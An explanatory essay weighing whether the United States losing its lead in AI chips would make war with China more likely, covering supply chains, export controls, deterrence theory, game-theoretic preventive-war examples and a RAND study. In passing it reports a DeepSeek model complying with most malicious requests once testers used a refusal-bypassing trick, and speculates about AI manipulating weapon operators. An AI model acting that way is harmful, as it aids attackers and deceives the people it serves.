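# Whether losing a dominant position in AI hardware raises military risk

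## What dominance in AI hardware is and how it can be lost

AI hardware means the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems, along with the memory, networks, data centres and factory tools those chips depend on. A state holds a dominant position when rivals cannot, within a few years, match or replace its share of the world's compute or its control of a stage in making chips. Compute is the amount of calculation a state or company can perform with the hardware it owns or rents. The United States and its allies own most of the advanced chips and control the tools that make them. Since 2018 the United States has used that position to slow China, mainly through export controls, government rules that ban sales abroad or require a licence for them.

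Well-informed people disagree about whether losing a dominant position in AI hardware would make war more likely, less likely, or neither, partly because nobody yet knows what a lead in compute is worth. For *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and found none who felt able to predict how AI will change relations between states. The paper leaves open whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the side that is behind loses by attacking and can tolerate the disadvantages of waiting. If AI's abilities jump at some threshold, a small lead could become a decisive one, and the weaker side may prefer to fight now rather than from a worse position later. Two analysts can therefore agree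 on every chip count and still disagree about the danger, and they may also be thinking of different kinds of lead or different risks.

### The stages of chip-making

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia and AMD design chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design them mostly for their own data centres; all four are American. They design the circuits with electronic design automation software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, an American subsidiary of a German company, hold about 70 percent of the market for this software, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a site that reposts policy research. The American share of design and design software is slipping slowly, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a paper by Reinsch and Junusova for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

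The factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines for the most advanced chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* (2026). These machines contain critical American components. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, explains that this lets Washington influence who can buy them, because it can press the Dutch government to refuse export licences by threatening to withhold the parts. China has leverage too, further down the supply chain, because it does about 90 percent of the world's refining of rare earths, metals that the wider electronics industry needs.

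Fabrication, the making of the chip itself, happens overwhelmingly in Taiwan. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90 percent of the world's fabrication at advanced nodes, the newest generations of the manufacturing process. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) places Samsung and Intel well behind TSMC at the 3-nanometre node, to which the next AI chips are moving.

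The processor made in this step, called the logic chip, is useless for large AI models without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins the logic chip and memory on a thin silicon wiring layer, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC cannot meet demand for this packaging, so some orders now go to other firms, including SPIL, Amkor and Intel.

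The scarcest of these inputs limits total output, and which input is scarcest has changed over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the scarcest in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. As TSMC expanded that capacity, memory became the scarcest, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Logic was less scarce because the four designers took only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more. A state that seized or copied one stage of production would therefore gain little if it still lacked the scarcest input.

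Finished chips go into data centres, which supply them with power and cooling. Private companies owned about 80 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Späth, so a national lead in compute is mostly held by firms.

### Owning, making and denying

Dominance in AI hardware can mean owning the most compute, making the best chips, or being able to keep those chips from others, and a state can have one of these without having all three.

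A country's share of AI hardware depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* counts by location, and put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the home country of the company that bought them, and leaves smuggled chips out of China's total. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi is therefore Emirati by location and American by ownership. Its user may be a third party, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks use separately for this reason. For military purposes, what a country's firms own also differs from what its government could use in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this gap as "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a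 decision to harness compute for national purposes and that capacity being in operation. A country with fewer chips but closer ties between its data centres and its armed forces might do better on that measure.

No country makes the best chips alone. American firms design them, but the American advantage in compute depends on factories in Taiwan, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025). TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but the chips made there must go back to Taiwan for finishing until TSMC moves advanced packaging to Arizona too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can reach meaningful independence before 2030.

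Denial depends on chokepoints, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. American controls also apply to foreign firms. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a rule that, from 2020, covered any company in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics firm. In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to chipmaking tools and other chips. But the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold chokepoints of their own, and CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that the success of the American strategy depends on whether those governments can impose matching controls.

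China can also withhold supplies from the United States. In May 2025 the US government told makers of chip-design software that they would need licences to sell to Chinese customers. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

### What counts as military risk

Military risk has three parts: the chance of war, the damage if war comes, and the chance of losing it. These can move in opposite directions. As an invented example, suppose a leading state faces a 10 percent chance of war with its rival over the next decade, chiefly because the rival fears falling too far behind to recover. If war comes, the leader has a 20 percent chance of losing. The rival then catches up and becomes less fearful, so the chance of war drops to 5 percent. But because the two sides are now evenly matched, the leader's chance of losing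 a war rises to 50 percent. The overall chance that the leader fights and loses has therefore risen from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. If evenly matched states also fight longer wars, the expected damage may have risen too. Someone who wants above all to avoid war would welcome this change, but a defence planner in the leading state would not, even if they agreed on the facts.

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from pre-emption, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent. Writers on AI often blur the two. Pruet and colleagues, for example, call a strike on a rival's AI programme preemptive even where the threat is the rival's future advantage.

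A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. Chip controls fit this pattern, and they can worsen relations between the United States and China even if neither government wants a war. The United States restricts chip sales to protect its lead. China sees this as an attempt to hold it down, so it restricts rare earth exports and funds its own chip factories. The United States then treats those factories as a reason to tighten its controls.

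Mutual deterrence is peace that lasts because each side can inflict unacceptable harm on the other. Among nuclear powers, it requires weapons that would survive a first attack, and submarines provide many of these because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress at the earlier pace, while new American missile submarines would still be entering service. If a lead in compute brought a lead in such research, a change in who leads in compute could affect the nuclear balance.

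### Five ways to lose the lead

A rival can build its own chips. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is developing a 5-nanometre process that would cost far more than TSMC's but give Huawei a supply of near-frontier AI chips that sanctions could not block. Späth describes a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen who reverse-engineered the company's most advanced type of machine, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether their copy fully worked. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that American export controls clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance. This kind of loss is slow and fairly visible, which gives both governments time to adjust, but it is hard to reverse. Once the rival has working factories, the leader can no longer cut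 off its chip supply, and the rival has less to lose from a war that stops production in Taiwan.

A rival can also get hold of the leader's chips. When the United States restricted Nvidia's best products in 2022, the company cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Smugglers bring in other chips. Foreign customers can also rent advanced chips remotely through cloud services, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out. Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* reports that the administration is loosening controls on finished chips while Congress tries to tighten them.

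Selling or renting chips to a rival narrows the gap in compute but keeps the rival dependent on the leader. The leader can end a rental contract quickly and refuse to sell the next generation of chips, so it keeps some leverage that it would not have over a self-sufficient rival. Smuggling, by contrast, leaves each government unsure how much the other knows. That uncertainty can lead a state to overestimate a threat and strike early, or to overlook one.

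Destruction or blockade could remove the leader's supply, in which case war may cause the loss of the lead. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Beijing could see American dependence on Taiwan as a temporary opportunity, because an attack would slow American AI most before the factories abroad are ready. They add that China's decisions about the island will still depend mostly on politics. An earthquake could also halt production. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic for an AI chip about 16 weeks before shipment and packages it about 8 weeks before, so in either case deliveries would stop within months. The chips already in data centres would keep working, but the leader's stock would stop growing.

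Compute may spread to third countries. The United Arab Emirates plans a campus with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, Saudi Arabia wants 1.8 gigawatts by 2030, and the European Union aims to at least triple its capacity within five to seven years. Späth does not expect these plans to seriously challenge the United States and China, and American cloud companies will run much of the Emirati campus. The effect on risk depends on who controls the machines. Independent holders could rent compute to either side and would complicate any agreement to limit its use. A lead is also harder to destroy in one attack if its hardware is spread across many places.

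Finally, better software can make hardware matter less. In distillation, developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, nearly copying its abilities at a fraction of the cost. Späth reports that openly available models now catch up with the best closed ones in three to six months, down from more than six in early 2024. But DeepSeek, which matched leading models with far fewer chips, then had to delay its next release because it lacked compute. Newer models also perform better when they use more computation on each answer, so extra hardware still improves their performance after training ends. If software did close the gap, the leader could lose its advantage while keeping all its chips. Export controls on chips could not restore that advantage, and a rival's government that counted only data centres might not notice that its country had caught up.

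There are five competing views on how such a loss would affect the risk of war. The first is that a wide lead keeps the peace, because no rival starts a war it expects to lose. The second is that the shift itself is dangerous, because a state that sees its position worsening may fight before it worsens further. The third is that rough parity deters war, because neither side could hope for an easy victory. The fourth concerns compute spread across many states, which might check any single power or might create more chances for miscalculation. The fifth is that shares of hardware matter little, because armies, geography, nuclear weapons and skill in using AI matter far more.

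## The case that a wide lead keeps the peace

People who take this view think the American lead in compute restrains China. More compute lets American companies train more capable AI models and run more copies of them. Better models help armed forces gather intelligence, attack and defend computer networks, pick targets and design weapons. If China's forces are behind in these areas, its government will expect to lose a war, over Taiwan for instance, and so will not start one. If the United States loses its lead, China has one less reason to avoid war, and the United States is more likely to lose a war if one starts.

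Simple arithmetic shows why a state that expects to lose might not attack. Suppose a government values victory at 100 and puts the harm from fighting at 40, whether it wins or loses. War would leave it 20 worse off on average than peace if its chance of winning were 20 percent, and 10 better off if the chance were 50 percent. War becomes better than peace once the chance of winning passes 40 percent. The leading state could therefore lose much of its lead without raising the risk of war, and then a small further loss could lead the rival to attack. This calculation leaves out preventive war, which a wide lead could make more likely.

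### From chips to deterrence

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on AI competition with China. The Trump administration had recently decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip, and former officials from both parties' administrations urged Congress to keep the controls tight. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) that the H200 would help China improve capabilities including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones, precision strikes and the simulations that officers use to plan operations. Jon Finer, who held the same post under Biden, called the lead in compute the most important advantage the United States still has in AI in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026). Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass read out a passage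 on denying compute to adversaries, then told the committee he had taken it from the Trump administration.

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that dominance in AI can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first" (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). He also expects the lead to reinforce itself, because AI helps to improve AI.

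Pottinger, Finer and Mast all argued that chips bring military strength, but none of them argued that this strength would stop China from attacking. Pottinger came closest when he recalled Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which he said rattled the Soviet Union while the programme was still only research. He would be happy to see China spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place. That is an argument for exhausting a rival, which would not necessarily make it peaceful.

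In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes two possible futures. In the one it prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, an advantage it calls "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It does not explain how the deterrence would work, but it gives reasons to think that the military advantage would be large. Anthropic expects a government to field a new ability, such as coordinating drone swarms, within weeks of a model acquiring it. It also expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in other military technologies.

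Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The claim about weeks matters most here, because a one-year lead in models is of little use to an army that takes five years to adopt them.

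Hardware matters to this argument because governments can control it more easily than talent or ideas. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### The entente proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has developed this view furthest. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, expand its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it (the "carrot"). Amodei hopes that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer to take the benefits and "not fight a superior foe". He calls the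 best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In the invented example, the stick lowers the rival's chance of winning and the carrot makes peace worth more to it.

The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) similarly urged the United States to work with its allies to secure an advantage for democracies in the most advanced AI.

Amodei has held to the proposal since. When DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models in early 2025, he argued that this made chip controls more important. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared a country without powerful AI, facing a military that had it, to mice at war with humans. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because AI might find that side's missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons or attack the satellites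 that warn it of a launch. He concludes that democracies have to outclass autocracies militarily.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, proposes more detailed terms for the coalition. Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another with AI and renounce AI-powered repression. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally every country would join. The essay also describes a greater disadvantage for countries outside the coalition. A nation three years behind in AI, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

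Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has described the consequences of losing even more starkly: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Svab, who quotes him in The Epoch Times, consulted ten experts, and most thought the situation was serious but less apocalyptic than that. The examples of the swordsmen and the mice are conjectures about AI much more powerful than today's. If AI turns out to be one useful military technology among many, a three-year lag would matter far less.

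### Time to build AI carefully

A lead may also give developers time to make AI safe. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour delays its release. A company a year ahead of its competitor can accept that delay, but one only a few weeks ahead may lose its place. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies in both countries into releasing models without prudent checks, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Amodei would deny chips to autocracies for a few years so that democracies could use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully. The pressure of a close race could also raise the risk of war by leading armed forces to field AI before anyone knows how it behaves in a crisis.

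*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much of America's AI lead safety rules would use up. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which it equates to one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion in the United States mostly required companies to publish their safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report incidents. The post estimates that these rules, together with the next round that campaigners want, would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. An American model that could have been 10 times bigger than China's best would instead be about 9.8 times bigger. By contrast, selling China advanced chips could cut the American compute advantage to about twofold.

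These figures cover paperwork and testing. A six-month halt would use up half of a twelve-month lead, leaving less of it to deter rivals. The leader may also choose not to use its lead for caution. American companies race each other as well as China, and Amodei would rely on common legal rules to manage the race among them. He concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest regulation he has proposed.

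A wide lead does not reduce the pressure on the country behind to hurry. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic offers these findings as a reason to keep China behind, but the companies were already behind when they took so little care, and falling further back would give them more reason to hurry.

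Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* describes Anthropic's preference for scarce hardware and a few accountable companies as both a safety argument and a competitive one. That is a reason to want support from people who do not sell AI, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### The theory of preponderance

Political scientists worked out the general form of this argument long before modern AI. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that when one side is plainly stronger, it can get what it wants without fighting, and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. He was attacking an older tradition, which held that peace comes from a balance of power in which no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top and other powers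 below it, some satisfied with the existing order and some not. In his view, peace is most secure when the dominant state and its satisfied allies far outweigh the dissatisfied states, and least secure when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as the dominant state.

Robert Gilpin reached a related conclusion in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) by treating states as if they weighed gains against losses. He argued that an international order is stable as long as no state expects to gain more than it would lose by trying to change it. A dominant state keeps the expected losses high. It also has prestige, by which Gilpin meant a reputation for power, and other states usually defer to it without testing that power. The danger grows when another state becomes stronger while the rules and privileges still reflect the old ranking.

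Amodei's entente looks much like Organski's pyramid, with a leader, satisfied allies and an effort to win over everyone else. But Organski and Gilpin were writing about national power as a whole. Organski looked chiefly at population, economic productivity and a government's ability to mobilise both. Pottinger puts China's economy at a little under two-thirds the size of America's, a much smaller gap than the one in compute. The theory therefore supports the case for a lead in chips only if AI comes to outweigh the other sources of power. Amodei expects it to, calling AI the likely "dominant source of military and economic power for any nation".

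### Doubts and replies

A state strong enough to deter an attack could also start one. Organski expected the dominant state to be satisfied with the existing order, because it had shaped that order and benefited from it. Critics doubt that this describes the United States. An essay in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of handing more power to a government that had just invaded another country. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers the strategy contrary to America's own security interests, and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei's aims do go beyond preserving the existing order. He wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which Beijing could hardly regard as defensive.

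Amodei replies that democracies offer the best protection against autocratic uses of AI, if they accept limits themselves. He would ban them from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures, and build an international taboo against the worst uses. Finer adds that he is not calling for zero-sum competition or a complete break with China. But most of Amodei's limits protect the citizens of democracies, and apart from the taboo, they would do little to reassure a foreign government that feared an American attack.

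Deterrence also fails if the rival does not believe it would lose. There is good evidence that China's leaders know they are behind in chips. Pottinger notes that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies, and that Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for semiconductors that December. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

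But a government can admit its chips are worse and still expect to win a war. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders accept that their models will trail by a year or two and plan to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the Americans do. They do not really believe in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, so an American lead in reaching it does not frighten them much. The post relies mostly on private conversations, so it is weak evidence about Xi's own thinking. But if it is right, the American lead deters less than its size suggests.

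Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh better models, so it wants democracies to speed up their own adoption. Cyber weapons are also difficult to use as a deterrent, because a government must reveal a weapon for it to deter anyone, and the weapon may stop working once the other side fixes the flaw it exploits.

Holding the lead may itself provoke the rival, and some deterrence theorists expect states to sabotage any bid for dominance. Finer told the committee that Chinese officials had gradually moved American technology restrictions from a secondary complaint to the top of their list, alongside Taiwan. He takes this as a sign that the controls work, but it also suggests that they have added a serious grievance between two countries that could already fight over Taiwan.

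Supporters of the controls reply that restraint would not win goodwill. Pottinger estimated that China had spent $145 billion on its chip industry since 2014, and Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes years before the controls. Finer knows of no evidence that China would slow its drive for self-sufficiency if it could buy more American chips. Astral Codex Ten rejects the suggestion that the lead be kept modest so that China does not panic and redouble its efforts. It considers this too clever, since it means giving up an advantage now in the hope of a bigger one later. These are good replies to the claim that selling chips would make China stop building its own, but they do not show that China would feel equally threatened with or without the controls.

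Nuclear deterrence is the hardest case for supporters of a wide lead. Amodei fears that a Chinese lead in AI could undermine the American deterrent, and Chinese planners can apply the same reasoning to an American lead. He answers that the stakes are too high to let an autocracy gain such a lead first. He also thinks the United States has to hold its lead for only a few years, because powerful AI will probably arrive before China can make enough advanced chips. A Chinese planner who agreed with that forecast would conclude that China had only those few years to act.

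## The case that a shift in power brings war

A government that expects its country to be much weaker in a few years has a reason to fight now. On this view, a wide lead may be safe while it lasts, and parity may be safe once both sides are used to it, but the years in between are dangerous. The United States might fight to stop China from catching up, or China might fight before the American advantage becomes overwhelming. Either could do this without wanting more territory or influence.

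### The commitment problem

War destroys lives, money and weapons, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that governments know things about their own strength that others do not, and have reasons to bluff. Fearon showed that they can also fail when nobody is bluffing, because a state cannot bind itself not to use the strength it will have later. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises. This is called the commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several kinds of failed bargaining to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power.

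In a simple example, a leader and a follower dispute something worth 1 this year and a total of 9 in all later years. The winner of a war would keep all of it for good, but each side would lose 1 by fighting, whether it won or not. The leader would win a war today with probability 0.75. If they fought now, the leader could expect 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5, and the follower 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5. These add up to 8, so the war would waste 2. Both would therefore prefer any division of the 10 that gave the leader more than 6.5 and the follower more than 1.5.

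Now suppose the leader's chance of winning falls to q from next year. The follower could then fight over the remaining 9 and expect 9(1 − q) − 1, so it would accept nothing less in a negotiation, leaving the leader with at most 9q + 1. The follower can also give the leader all of this year's 1, but it has nothing more to give until next year. Peace is therefore worth at most 9q + 2 to the leader.

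Fighting is worth 6.5 to the leader, and peace is worth at most 9q + 2, where q is the leader's later chance of winning. The leader therefore does better by fighting if q is below 0.5. If its chance of winning will fall only to 0.6, peace can be worth up to 7.4 and the leader has no reason to fight. If the chance will fall to 0.4, peace is worth at most 5.6 and the leader attacks.

The follower would rather avoid this war, since it expects 1.5 from fighting today and 4.4 from peace. It would promise the leader an extra 0.9 out of its later share to make up the difference. But the leader knows that next year the follower will be able to get the full 4.4 by threatening to fight, so it can't rely on the promise. Both governments have all the facts, and both would be better off if the follower could make a binding promise.

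The leader in this example expects the two sides to settle once power has shifted, because war would still leave both worse off than a deal, so it does not fear a later attack by the follower. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching page, explains that the declining state fights because it would rather bear the losses of war while it can still get good terms than accept a peaceful settlement on bad terms later. A state that has already lost its lead no longer has this motive.

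### Size, speed and cost

The example can be put more generally. If w is the leader's chance of winning today and k is the cost of war to each side, the leader fights when

9(w − q) > (1 − w) + 2k.

The leader has reason to fight when the shift will take more from it than peace can offer in return. Peace can offer the share of the good in dispute this year that the leader would not expect to win by fighting, plus the losses that both sides avoid by not going to war. A small shift takes too little to be worth a war.

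A slow shift is also less dangerous than a fast one. The fall in the leader's chance of winning to 0.4 brought war when it happened within a year, but it does not when it is spread over three years. Suppose the good is worth 1 in each of the first three years and 7 after that, and the leader's chance falls in even steps from 0.75 in the first year to 0.4 in the fourth. The follower can let the leader have the whole good for three years, which is worth 3, and the leader can still get 7 × 0.4 + 1 = 3.8 after that. The total of 6.8 is slightly more than the 6.5 the leader would get by fighting at once. The leader would not gain by fighting in the second or third year either.

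The leader has even less reason to fight when war is more destructive. If each side loses 3 from fighting, whoever wins, the leader expects 4.5 from fighting now and up to 9q + 4 from peace, so it fights only if q, its later chance of winning, will be below about 0.06. If each side loses more than 3.25, the leader does not fight even if it expects no chance of winning later. The losses from nuclear war would far exceed a third of the value of almost anything two states could dispute, which is the main reason to doubt that a shift in AI would bring war between nuclear powers.

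A smaller shift in power can provoke an attack if both sides would lose less from it. If each side would lose only 0.1, a fall from 0.75 to just below 0.70 would be enough. A government that would never bomb a rival's data centres might therefore still sabotage them through computer networks. Lee argues in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* that declining states go to war when they plan a quick campaign of manoeuvre, and accept the shift when they expect a long war of attrition. If AI led generals to expect a quick victory, a shift of the same size could become more dangerous.

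### What this means for compute

The model is somewhat reassuring about the most visible way the United States could lose its lead, which is through the growth of China's chip industry. Chinese chip factories take years to build and improve, so the military balance shifts only a little in any one year. The United States can also slow their progress with export controls, which harm it far less than a war would. A change in compute matters only if it changes who would win a war. If China narrowed a tenfold American advantage to twofold and this barely affected the likely outcome of a war over Taiwan, the United States would have no reason to fight over the change.

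If AI's abilities jumped suddenly, a government that expected to fall behind as a result would face a large, fast shift in power, even if chip counts beforehand had given it little reason to worry.

China, as the follower, could face this problem if it expected the American lead to become decisive. With the same numbers, though, a follower with a 0.25 chance of winning would not attack, even if its chance were about to drop to zero. It expects 1.5 from a war today, while peace can still be worth 2 because the leader would rather concede a little than fight. A follower that has partly caught up and has an even chance of winning expects 4 from a war, so it attacks if its chance will soon fall below about 0.22.

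A rival that has partly caught up and then expects to fall behind again is therefore more dangerous than one that was always far behind. American policy has moved between restricting chip sales to China and allowing them. If the United States sold China chips for several years and then cut it off just as AI seemed about to become decisive, it would put China in something close to this position.

In this example, the distant follower keeps the peace only because the leader also wants to avoid the losses of war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) would reduce those losses, partly because a system can be copied for free. If the leader could later fight without losses, it would have no reason to concede anything. Peace would then be worth only 1 to the follower, and even a 0.25 chance of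 winning would make it attack. A government that feared for its survival might attack at even lower odds.

The United States and China could each believe that it is losing ground to the other, even though they cannot both be right. An American official may look at Chinese factories and open models and conclude that the American lead is nearly gone. A Chinese official may look at American data centres and conclude that China will never catch up. Each country would then have a motive to act early, before its position gets worse.

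A decline that nobody notices, as might happen if better software closed the gap, would not cause a preventive war. It could still leave the United States unprepared for a war that started for some other reason.

The risk of war also depends on whether the shift can be undone. Renting chips keeps China dependent on the United States, which partly solves the commitment problem, while making them in its own factories does not. To avoid a preventive war, the United States might therefore prefer to lose part of its lead through rentals, as long as China does not use the rented chips to build its own supply. But China would have to accept permanent exposure to American pressure, and its spending on self-sufficiency suggests it will not.

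### When RAND expects preventive attacks

RAND, an American research organisation, has applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to a rival. They treat this as a political question and assume for the sake of argument that rapid technical progress continues. RAND later published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The study's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) set out in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

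The first variable is the size of the expected shift in the balance of power. A state has most reason to attack when it expects a large shift that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival. In the worked example, this shift is the fall from 0.75 to q. A state would expect a small shift from a Chinese chip factory that slowly improves, and a large one from a research system that seemed about to start improving itself.

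RAND's next variable is how well different preventive strategies would work. The worked example assumes that victory is permanent, but destroying a rival's data centres might only delay the rival. Suppose that victory lets the leader hold the good for three years, after which the rival has rebuilt and the two sides bargain over the remaining 7. With q at 0.4, victory is then worth 6.8 instead of 10. War is worth 0.75 × 6.8 − 1 = 4.1, well below the 5.6 that peace is worth, so the leader does not attack. Chip factories take longer to replace than data centres, and engineers' knowledge is harder to destroy than either. An attack on the source of chips would therefore delay the rival longer than an attack on installed chips, but an American attack on production in Taiwan would destroy the supply on which the American lead depends.

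The third variable is how much the attacker would lose by using those strategies, including through retaliation. The losses vary greatly between a covert cyberattack, an air strike and an invasion. This variable has to be considered together with the previous one, because a strategy with small losses that does not work is no more attractive than an effective one that starts a nuclear war.

The last variable is how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable. If a government believes it will have to fight eventually, avoiding war today only delays it, and the remaining choice is when to fight. American and Chinese leaders who thought they were bound to fight over Taiwan would worry more about a shift in AI than leaders who thought the island's status could stay unsettled for decades.

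In a report quoted by Import AI, Burdette and Demelash say an attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", and most likely if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets AGI first. But they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start a preventive war than one trying to prevent a monopoly.

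That finding fits the example of the distant follower. A state with a monopoly on AGI has a strong position to protect and a good chance of winning a war, while a state without AGI has less to protect and worse odds. This suggests that the United States would be more likely to attack than China if an American company reached AGI first and a Chinese company was about to follow. The finding is less relevant to losing a hardware lead today, when neither country has a monopoly on anything comparable.

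Under this framework, advising governments about AI could raise the risk of war. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that officials are more likely to consider an attack if they believe AI will be immensely powerful. Keeping quiet would leave them unprepared for the technology, and he does not think most people would accept that. But those who argue, as Amodei does, that AI will soon decide the balance of power are also promoting the belief on which a preventive attack would depend.

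### How racing adds to the danger

In an arms race, rivals build up military strength quickly in response to each other. Because they don't always build at the same speed, one side gets ahead for a time, and the other has to decide whether it can catch up. A race can therefore produce a series of shifts in the military balance, each with its own commitment problem.

AI makes a shift in power harder to manage because the same chips train commercial and military models. China cannot tell from the size of an American data centre whether it threatens the Chinese armed forces, and may assume that it does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that tests of what models can do are often wrong. The two governments may therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both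 may enter a war expecting to win. One may also not know that the other has already broken into its networks.

Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time to make decisions in a crisis. A weaker state that is falling behind might hand some decisions about nuclear launches to machines. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word.

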